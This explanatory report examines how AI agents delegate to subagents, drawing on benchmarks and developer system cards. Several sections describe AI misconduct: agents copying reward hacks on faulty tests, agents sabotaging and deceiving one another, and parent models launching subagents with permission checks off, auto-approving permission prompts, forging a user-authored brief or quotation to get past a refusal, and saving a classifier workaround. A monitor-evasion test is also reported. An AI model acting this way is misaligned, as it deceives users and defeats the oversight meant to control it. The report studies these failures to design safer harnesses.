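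Codex's spreadsheet feature gives each subagent 30 minutes by default, but these individual limits add up. With one subagent per row and six running at a time, a 60-row job in which every subagent got stuck would take five hours to fail. The whole job needs its own deadline, and the harness should stop the run early if the first few subagents all time out.

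## What happens when subagents, or the parent itself, misbehave?

A model can catch many faults in the work of its copies, but it shouldn't be their only supervisor. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, and a parent that accepts one bad piece of work can encourage more of it. In rare cases, the parent itself has tried to get around the user's limits.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn it from one another, using 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

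Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. Agents cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

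When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The harness labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the record came from live teammates and a problem that tempted one agent was likely to tempt the others. A later experiment avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

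| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat still made a large difference. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the problem doesn't affect every model.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, though some might have done so anyway. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat provides both a working method and apparent permission to use it, and that a rejection removes only the permission.

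### What this means for a parent

Vaid's agents were peers with no parent. Subagents usually don't see each other's work, so a cheat has fewer ways to spread between them. But a parent can spread it by merging the code into a repository that later subagents read, or by pasting it into a brief as an example. The parent's acceptance of the work could then have the same effect as the label in the shared record, though Vaid didn't test this.

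A parent could easily miss such a cheat, because the visible tests would all pass. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. In the parser example, the parent could hold back a few tests, or ask another subagent to write some from the parser's specification.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 lone agents that received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Of the results, this one applies most directly to briefs, because a parent that writes "you're finished when all the tests pass" may create the same temptation. It would be safer to add that a test could be wrong and that reporting a faulty test is a good result.

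Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty reduced copying more with some models than with others. The rate fell from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with Luna.

After a parent catches a subagent cheating, launching a new subagent looks safer than resuming the same one. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose record had been empty for the first problem too, and 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. A fork would be a poor replacement if the parent has read the cheat, because the fork would inherit the cheat in its context.

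The new subagent still needs to know what went wrong, and the parent can describe the fault without including the rejected code. But Vaid leaves to future research whether removing a rejected cheat from view stops it from spreading.

Cheating doesn't always spread. Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbours' code, none of it labelled as accepted. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

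It is also hard to tell how strongly such behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that shared ways to cheat through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have encouraged existing misbehaviour more than it caused new cases.

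### Copies make the same choices

Agents built on the same model can also fail in the same way without copying each other. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents began work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. Over half chose one of two kinds of project, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

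Agents that share a strategy can overload a system, though sharing a branch name is harmless. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues with limited capacity, the agents flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

Agreement among subagents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. As an invented example, suppose each of five subagents gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong about once in 3,000 tasks (0.2⁵). But if half of each subagent's errors came from a blind spot that affects all five on the same tasks, they would all be wrong in about 10% of tasks. A parent would gain little from asking more copies the same question.

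Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike because their contexts will differ. Differing contexts help when subagents have different subtasks, but much less when the parent sends several copies the same brief to confirm a result.

### Naming one agent chief executive

One possible solution to these problems is to put a single agent in charge. Anthropic tried this with groups of 10 to 80 agents, which had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the kinds of team to form, and a third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

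The prompts made little difference. All the versions produced bad games with confusing interfaces and unplayable speeds. The choice of model mattered more for coordination. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share while also working on shared files.

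The experiment is weak evidence against having a parent, because the chief executive got its authority only from the prompt, while a real parent can launch and stop its subagents. But it suggests that a title alone won't make an agent a good supervisor.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions couldn't all be carried out. In each four-hour episode, three copies of one Claude model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

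Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. The agents also took steps to protect their own work, some of them deceptive. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- force, where one agent shut the others out;
- passivity, where all but one gave up;
- truce, where they all agreed to a resolution;
- no settlement by the end.

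With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But more capable models weren't consistently gentler. Mythos-class agents often shut the others out before resolving the conflict productively, and in some episodes they ended it by force and later reversed this.

A truce can also produce the wrong result for the user. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust considered measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This was better than sabotage, but the choice of language belonged to the people who set the tasks. In many of the other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene.

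A parent is better placed to prevent such a conflict, since it writes all the briefs and can compare them before launching any subagents. It should tell subagents which other agents are working on the same files, and that an unexpected change may be another agent's work. But two main agents working for different users on one repository don't see each other's briefs, so their users or the harness would have to coordinate them.

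### When the parent loosens the rules

Some of the best evidence about parent agents that misbehave comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about tests of a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes cases in which the model started subagents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. Automatic monitoring of internal use found this in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model), mostly in earlier versions. In one case, Anthropic's controls stopped an early version from switching off permission checks for a new agent, so it wrote a script to approve that agent's permission prompts automatically.

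Newer models still do this occasionally. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Fable 5.1 preparing scripts to launch agents with permission checks off, although Fable was running in auto mode. This happened in fewer than 0.001% of completions. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the September category is narrower. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so neither rate describes its newest models.

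These rates understate the risk per delegation, because most completions don't launch a subagent. If one completion in 100 launched one, 0.01% of all completions would equal 1% of launches, and 0.001% would equal 0.1%. The monitoring also counts only the cases it detects.

In the most revealing case in the September card, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. A subagent rightly refused to post it without a direct order from the user, and Fable noted in its reasoning that a message from another agent isn't consent. Fable then tried to launch a new subagent with a brief written as if it came from the user. The brief claimed that the user had written the review and told the subagent not to ask for confirmation. Auto mode blocked the launch.

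In another case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A quotation in a brief therefore doesn't prove that the user said it. For approvals, the harness should copy or link to the user's original message, so that the parent can't alter it.

A parent's workaround can also outlast the session. During an outage of auto mode's classifier, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a workaround for future outages and saved it as a skill. Any later agent that loaded the skill could have used it to avoid the classifier's check, much as Vaid's agents got a working cheat from the shared record.

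Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 may distort users' wishes slightly more often when it instructs subagents, although changes to its internal safeguards and subagent instructions could explain the difference. More encouragingly, employees reported that when Mythos Preview directed subagents, it noticed wrong conclusions that would have misled earlier models and followed up until it had good reason to trust the result.

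### Using a different model as the checker

A copy of a model can check that model's work well when the rule is clear. The AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats in Vaid's experiment ran on Luna, the same model that wrote such cheats when it had a task to complete. The rule seems to have been easier for Luna to apply when reviewing. But the cheats broke an explicit rule in code the reviewer could read, so the result doesn't show that Luna would catch its own subtler mistakes.

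Checkers' favouritism towards models from their own developer appears to be a smaller problem than shared blind spots. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude had produced them and sometimes naming another developer's model. It was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told the transcripts were Claude's. A harness can avoid this bias by not telling the checker which model did the work.

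A checker from another developer is less likely to share the subagent's blind spots, but no developer's models are reliably better. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. So it makes sense to test possible checkers on the kind of work the subagents will do. Using another developer's model also means sending it the code or data under review, which some users can't allow.

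A checker may also be weaker than the agent it monitors. Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task on a Linux machine without alerting Opus 4.8, which read its whole transcript. With the most effective instructions Anthropic found, about 22% of attempts succeeded unnoticed when extended thinking was off, and 13% when it was on. Ordinary subagents don't get such instructions, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to normal.

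Developers' tests could miss problems that appear only when agents work in groups. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated behavioural audit covers scenarios with several agents fairly thinly. Vaid recommends letting new models see other agents' graded work during testing, since a model that rarely cheats alone may behave very differently in a team.

### Letting the harness decide

Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can pursue a legitimate goal through steps that nobody authorised, so the surrounding system should decide whether the agent may take a new action. Soto proposes requiring fresh authorisation from outside the agent whenever the task changes in an important way. Fable's attempt to post the review is an example of a legitimate goal pursued through an unauthorised step, because the user wanted the review posted, but not by an agent posing as the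 user.

With this approach, the parent doesn't judge its own workaround. In the September card, auto mode blocked the brief written as if it came from the user and an attempt to launch an agent without permission checks. If a subagent refuses a task, the parent can keep launching others until one agrees. To prevent this, the harness could also record the refusal and require the user's approval before the parent gives the task to another subagent.

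But somebody has to define which changes require a new authorisation. If the definition is too broad, users will face more prompts than they can read carefully, and if it is too narrow, a parent can drift away from the request in small steps. The harness may also enforce the wrong standard. In Vaid's teams, an automatic rule accepted every cheat that passed the visible tests, and marking them as accepted helped the cheating spread.

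### Referring problems to a person

Some decisions need a person because the agents don't have the authority to make them. However much they checked, the three agents could not have learned which language their users would prefer. To limit approval fatigue, the harness should refer decisions to a person only in cases such as conflicting instructions, a subagent's refusal or suspected cheating.

A subagent's objection should reach the user even if the parent doesn't pass it on. When the subagent refused to post the review, its objection went to the parent, Fable, which tried to work around it. If the harness had also shown the refusal to the user, they could have settled the matter with one message. The harness should pause the disputed work until the user answers and let unrelated subagents continue.

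Warnings are much more useful before a cheat has been accepted than after. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. A subagent's warning about a faulty test should therefore reach the user before the parent accepts any work that passes the test.

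## How well do current models delegate, and when does it pay?

Current models can split a task and hand out the parts, but they are worse at deciding whether to delegate and at combining the results. Delegation helps most reliably when the parts are independent and involve much more text than the parent needs. On tightly connected work, such as most changes to a codebase, a single agent usually does as well or better for less money.

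### SwarmBench: a parent that can't do the work itself

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as parents on 400 problems, 50 for each of eight tasks. The parent couldn't use tools or answer on its own, and the harness hid part of the material from it. The parent had to launch subagents, choose a model for each from a pool of six cheap models, give each a role, tools and a brief, and combine the results.

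The table gives scores out of 100 for the strongest parent, GPT-5.4, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested both as a parent and alone.

| Task | GPT-5.4 as parent | Haiku 4.5 as parent | Haiku 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve olympiad-level maths problems | 83.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Download the right files from among near-duplicates | 87.8 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Answer questions about two dozen or more documents | 48.8 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
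| Review a research paper from several angles | 77.2 | 78.2 | 65.4 |
| Find the cause of a software failure | 10.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Direct scouts and carriers in a treasure hunt | 10.3 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Write a long survey of several papers | 48.2 | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| Fill in a large table from web searches | 38.7 | 19.1 | 7.0 |
| Average | 50.5 | 33.1 | 23.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with an average of 43.5, and the weakest parent, Qwen3-30B, averaged 25.2. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

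Haiku gained most from delegating on the long documents, where separate contexts should help, and did worse as a parent than alone at downloading files. Haiku could assign work to other models in the pool, such as GPT-5-mini, so the comparison isn't quite one model against itself. We can't tell whether GPT-5.4 would have done better alone, because Gao and colleagues ran only the six cheap models as single agents.

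Some of Haiku's gain came from spending more. When a lone Haiku could keep revising its work until it had cost as much as the group, its score for long surveys rose from 26.2 to 31.3, about a third of the way to the group's 40.5. The group also still scored higher on long documents and web tables, but not on software failures.

Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how well the parent arranged the work, since subagents that wait for each other or repeat each other's searches add little.

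### What the judge model looked for

A judge model also read the record of each run and marked the parent out of 100 on three skills:

- **Dividing the task:** whether the parts matched the problem's structure, without repeating one part under two names.
- **Delegating:** whether each subagent had a clear, bounded task, a role that didn't overlap with another's, and a suitable model.
- **Using the results:** whether the parent compared reports, resolved disagreements and changed course when the evidence required it.

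Models scored lowest on using their subagents' results, and the weaker models struggled with it most. A parent agent can lose marks by waiting for a report and then ignoring it, or by trusting one subagent when another contradicts it.

Model judges also affect half of the task scores. They decide whether a maths answer is correct and how well an agent understood the documents, and they contribute to the scores for paper reviews and long surveys. The paper-review score includes a mark for how well the agents collaborated, which could put an agent working alone at a disadvantage. By contrast, ordinary software checks the downloaded files and the treasure.

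Gao and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.80. These correlations are high enough to separate strong parents from weak ones, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

Parents did better when they received notes from earlier runs. The notes contained general workflows, small tricks and descriptions of how each model in the pool had performed. With them, GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long surveys. The model descriptions helped most, so a parent seems to benefit from knowing what its subagents are good at.

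However, these notes came from runs on the same benchmark, and some don't carry over to other work. Haiku's score on web tables fell from 19.1 to 11.4 when it received notes from the long-document task.

### MS-Eval: deciding whether to delegate

*MS-Eval* lets the parent choose whether to delegate, whereas SwarmBench requires it to. It compares each result with what the same model achieves working alone. Its 166 office tasks cover areas such as course administration, online shops, stock data and academic research. In one task, the agent has to choose five papers from a local archive and produce a spreadsheet and a slide deck about them.

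The researchers wrote a delegation plan for every task, stating when to launch subagents, which kind to use, and what each should do. They judged that 89 tasks called for subagents and 77 didn't. The table shows how eight models behaved when they could choose from a set of specialised subagents.

| Model | Didn't delegate when the plan called for it | Delegated when the plan didn't | Tasks gained / lost compared with working alone | Change in success rate (points) |
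|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 26 / 9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 20 / 3 | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 16 / 9 | +4.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 26 / 20 | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 7 / 5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 11 / 11 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 15 / 22 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 9 / 45 | −21.7 |

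GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, which added $4.20 to the average cost of a task and made it fail 45 tasks it could solve alone. Delegation raised Qwen 3.8 Max's success rate by 10.2 percentage points and added about $1.00 to the cost of each task, or roughly $10 for each additional task solved. Kimi K3 was the only model to improve its success rate while cutting cost and steps.

But the last two columns overstate how much subagents contributed. In 13 of the 26 tasks that Kimi K3 gained, and 24 of the 26 that MiniMax M3 gained, the parent never launched a subagent. The option to delegate came with extra instructions and examples, which may have changed how the parent worked. The case counts also imply that each model ran each task only once with the option and once without it, so chance probably explains some of the gains and losses.

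The table is also weak evidence that open models delegate better than closed ones. Every model ran in Kimi Code, a harness made by Kimi's developer. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at medium reasoning effort, while Kimi K3 and the GLM models ran at maximum.

### Does a perfect plan help?

In another test, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash their own plans, and it followed them almost exactly. On the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as when it worked alone. In the runs that succeeded, it took about 13% fewer steps, counting only the slowest subagent in each parallel batch, but cost about 3.2 times as much.

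A single agent may be able to complete a task that *MS-Eval* counts as needing subagents. Its plans are designed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploration out of the parent's context, so a parent that ignores them may have made a sensible choice. *MS-Eval*'s overall index multiplies the measured benefits by how closely the delegation matched the plan, which is why Kimi K3 came only fourth.

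The available roles also affected how often a model delegated. With three general roles, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to delegate in 52.8% of the tasks that called for it, and delegated in 9.0% of those that didn't. With specialised roles such as financial analyst and report builder, it failed to delegate in 16.8% of the tasks that called for it, and delegated in 57.1% of those that didn't. A developer who adds a specialist for every kind of work should therefore expect the parent to delegate more often, including on tasks that don't call for it.

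These scores rely less on a model than SwarmBench's do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labels what each subagent was doing so that software can match that work to the plan. The labels affect the overall index but not the columns in the table above.

### How delegation goes wrong

When delegation turned a success into a failure, the most common cause was that one subagent's mistake spread. This caused 33 of 45 such failures for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 of 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. In one task about teaching assistants' workloads, a subagent took only a few steps and returned a summary that left out important details. The subagents that built the spreadsheet, the notes and the email relied on this summary. Sol failed after 41 steps, although it had solved the task alone in 21.

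Needless delegation was the main problem in another 124 cases, where the task succeeded but cost more money and took at least as many steps as it did with one agent. For a literature review, DeepSeek V4 Flash sensibly launched five subagents to research five topics. It then launched a sixth to write the report, which took 70 steps. The whole run took 97 steps, compared with 51 for one agent.

Two models' attempts at a course-enrolment task show how much it matters whether subagents run in parallel or one after another. GLM-5.3 had subagents read the course data in parallel, then had three more produce the spreadsheet, the slides and an online sheet at the same time. It finished in 23 steps, compared with 36 without subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol launched four subagents one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 without subagents.

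### Some models just like to delegate

Models differ widely in how often they launch subagents, but how often a model delegates doesn't predict how much it benefits. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a set of accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 launched subagents in 89% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12% to 13%. But a harness that supported subagents changed Fable's score by less than a point. Only Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69% of runs, clearly gained from that harness. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better performance.

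Newer models can also do the opposite and not delegate at all. *Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) asked agents to build a server that runs a language model, and scored each server by the income it would earn per hour of GPU time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were allowed to use subagents, but neither launched any. When the benchmark required them to delegate at least five subtasks, Opus's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09.

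The benchmark attributes Sol's result to how it divided the work. The server it built with subagents handled half as many requests at once and lacked some standard ways to speed up a model. The benchmark compared only one pair of runs per model, so the exact figures mean little, but requiring every agent to delegate still looks unwise.

### The case for subagents

The best-known argument for subagents comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2025 that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

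Anthropic's group of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent used about four times as many as a chat, so adding subagents multiplied token use by a little under four. Anthropic thought the extra tokens explained much of the benefit. On the search test BrowseComp, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

That result is outdated because the models are several generations old, and the comparison also didn't give both sides the same budget. SearchSwarm and AOrchestra later reported gains too, but better training and weak baselines explain part of them.

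Some newer evidence does control for cost or length, including Haiku's equal-cost results in SwarmBench. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) also does so, on a ledger-reconciliation task. It first measured how a single agent's performance changed over a long task and how much a handoff reduced success. It then used both measurements to predict when a chain of agents working five steps each would start to outperform a single agent. As predicted, the chain did better at every length tested, even though two parts of the task required information from much earlier.

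Subagents can also save tokens, at least in theory. An agent rereads its history at every step, so if each step adds *c* tokens, it rereads *cT*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens over *T* steps. At 1,000 tokens per step, one agent taking 100 steps would reread 4.95 million tokens. Four subagents taking 25 steps each would reread 1.2 million in total, plus whatever they have to pass to one another.

In practice, each subagent also has to load instructions and tools, understand its task and write a report. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* puts the cost at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent for equivalent tasks. It also warns that a group of agents often takes longer overall, even though they work in parallel, because they do much more computation. The main benefit of using a group is more thorough work.

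### The case against

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising companies to merge many of their subagents into the main agent. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that, in several companies' products, one agent with skills often produced better work than a set of subagents, and was often cheaper and faster. Skills give an agent specialist instructions only when it needs them, which removes one of the main reasons for having specialist subagents.

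One company used about a dozen specialist subagents for customer service, which made it hard to keep a consistent tone and added delays that customers noticed. Anthropic thinks companies often create such systems because each team builds its own agent.

Anthropic bases this advice on its experience with customers and has published no test results to support it. But the company sells tokens, so it has no obvious commercial reason to recommend a design that uses fewer.

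Graham Neubig, one of the developers of OpenHands, made a similar argument when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were current. Neubig, in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, gave three objections to dividing software work among fixed roles:

- The structure may not fit the problem. For example, a checker may need to search the code, but only the agent that locates faults has the search tools.
- Each handoff can lose details that a later agent needs.
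- Several agents mean more prompts and code to maintain.

His alternative was one agent with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. The objection about fixed roles applies less to products like Claude Code and Codex, because their parent agents decide what to delegate as they work. Losing details in handoffs is still a problem.

There is also a mathematical argument for using one agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* is a message written from *C*. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so:

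*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that makes perfect use of *C* will therefore do at least as well as one that sees only *M*. The experiments supported this for questions that require linking several facts, where single agents matched or beat groups when both had the same number of reasoning tokens.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that an agent can use everything in its context. Because of context rot, a parent agent may do better with a clear 200-word report than with 60,000 tokens of logs, even though the logs contain more information. The inequality also covers only information already in *C*. A subagent that searches the web may find something that a single agent would not have had enough context left to look for.

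### Independent or connected parts

The evidence for subagents comes mainly from searching, reading and research, where one part of the work seldom depends on the details of another. Many of the failures are in coding, because a choice in one file can affect several others.

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) tests this explanation. It represents a run as a graph in which each step is a point. A line connects two steps if removing the earlier one from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse. Some lines are bridges, meaning that removing one would split the graph into two separate pieces. A bridge is a good place to delegate because only one step's information has to cross it.

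Their system, SAIGE, tries to predict these bridges during the work and launches subagents only there. The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent | SAIGE | Three other systems with several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 75.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 |
| NL2Repo | Building software from a written description | 54.1 | 53.3 | 45.4 to 52.3 |
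| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 52.8 | 55.7 | 50.9 to 54.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 74.4 | 62.8 to 67.2 |

A single agent did best on both coding benchmarks, and SAIGE did best on the other two. The results with DeepSeek V4 Pro were similar, except that SAIGE was slightly ahead on NL2Repo. SAIGE used about as many input tokens as a single agent on the everyday tasks, so the gain there didn't come from reading more. When Yuan and colleagues examined the runs afterwards, they found fewer bridges in the coding tasks.

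Splitting a task in the wrong place seems to do more harm than missing a chance to split it. On everyday tasks, SAIGE's score relative to its token use depended more on avoiding false bridges than on finding every real one. If a system splits the work where no bridge exists, a subagent can wait for information that never arrives. A parent that isn't sure whether two parts are independent should therefore keep them together.

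Allowing more agents or more levels of subagents didn't help either. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on the everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 71.8 with up to four agents and one level of subagents. Allowing six agents lowered the score to 64.0 and nearly doubled the input tokens. Keeping the limit at four agents but allowing three levels gave a score of 63.2. These tasks had fewer than three bridges on average, so extra agents had little separate work to do.

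Consistent with these results, Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context each part needs rather than by role. The agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests, because it already knows how the feature works. Research on the Asian and European markets can go to separate subagents, because neither needs the other's notes. In one experiment that divided work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

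### Cheap or costly checking

Delegation is also more worthwhile when the parent can check the result using few tokens. Suppose a subagent reads 60,000 tokens to find the line that causes a bug. If the parent can confirm the finding by running one test, it might use 1,000 tokens. But if the subagent concludes that no file in the project has a certain fault, the parent may have to read most of the same files to be sure, so delegating would save it very little context.

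Checking is a good task to delegate, because a subagent can test a result without knowing how it was produced. In *MS-Eval*, subagents that checked and repaired the work accounted for seven of the 20 tasks that Qwen 3.8 Max gained. Anthropic warns that checkers tend to stop after one or two successful tests, so the brief should tell them to run the full set and try inputs that should fail.

### Reversible or irreversible actions

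A bad deletion can do more harm than a bad search, which wastes money, because the deletion may be permanent. Neither main benchmark compares delegation on reversible and irreversible actions, so the best evidence is indirect. Xu and colleagues found that hierarchies of agents took actions the user had reserved far more often than single agents did, which is a good reason not to delegate such actions.

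Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, once argued against using several agents because agents working in parallel made conflicting choices about style and unusual cases. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the company now uses them successfully when several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. This keeps many of the benefits of parallel research and avoids most of the conflicts.

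The parent can divide the work in both earlier examples this way. Running the parser's tests suits a subagent, because the log is long, the answer is short and the parent can rerun a test. The parent should normally make the fix itself, since it has discussed the two suspect functions with the user. For the old branches, a subagent could list the candidates for deletion, with each one's last commit and whether it exists on the remote. The parent would then show the user the list and delete only the branches the user confirms.

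A subagent may still be the safer choice for a risky step if the harness can give it much narrower permissions than the parent has. Neubig also accepts that separate agents make sense when one of them has access to privileged information, or when they act for different people. In those cases the separation is worthwhile even if a single agent would do the work better.

### What users complain about

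Researchers choose the tasks in benchmarks, so user complaints are a useful complement. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. A model found 6,623 reports of failure in 4,367 of the posts, and the researchers sorted these reports into 23 types. The study is about people delegating to agents, so it is only indirect evidence about agents delegating to subagents.

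The most common complaint, in 15.4% of reports, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Ignored instructions made up 13.0%, departures from the agreed plan 11.5%, and false accounts of what the agent had done 10.3%. Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from about 31% to 21%, while complaints about wasted resources and about agents stopping too late or too early became more common.

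Only 42 reports (0.6%) involved an agent launching subagents it shouldn't have or giving them too much power. The problem may be more common than that, because the model that classified the posts missed about a third of the failures in a test sample, and people can't report failures they didn't notice.

A follow-up survey of 73 experienced users supports that caution. How often participants had experienced a type of failure had almost no relation to how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, and they rated misuse of subagents as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

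Participants who had experienced a failure were more likely to suggest changing the instructions or checking the work by hand, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest changing permissions. The experienced users may have described what was easiest to do, so this is weak evidence against firm permissions.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures whether a parent notices when a subagent goes beyond its instructions. SwarmBench comes closest in its download task, where unwanted files lower the score, but it counts the files left at the end and doesn't measure whether the parent noticed them. *MS-Eval* confines subagents to their own workspaces and scores success by the finished task. A run might still count as a success if a subagent produced the right spreadsheet but also changed a record nobody had asked it to touch.

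*MS-Eval* also runs without human involvement, so an agent gains nothing by stopping to ask the user, even when a careful assistant would. Neither benchmark scores whether the brief preserves the user's limits, so a model could learn to do well on both while dropping conditions such as "ask me before you delete anything on the remote".

Real projects also change while subagents are working. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) partly covers this with 41 scenarios in which new files can arrive between rounds and change the correct answer. Every parent gets the same pool of subagents, so the scores reflect how well the parent manages them. The permission scores described earlier also come from this paper, but a parent can grant exactly the right permissions and still miss a subagent that misuses them.

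Researchers could test for this by including runs in which a scripted subagent finishes its task, takes one extra action that the user had ruled out, and leaves that action out of its report. The parent could find the action by checking the files or the log. Researchers would record whether the parent noticed, whether it stopped further work, and whether it told the user. Other runs would need honest subagents, because a parent that treats every report as suspicious would catch every overstep but be too slow to use.
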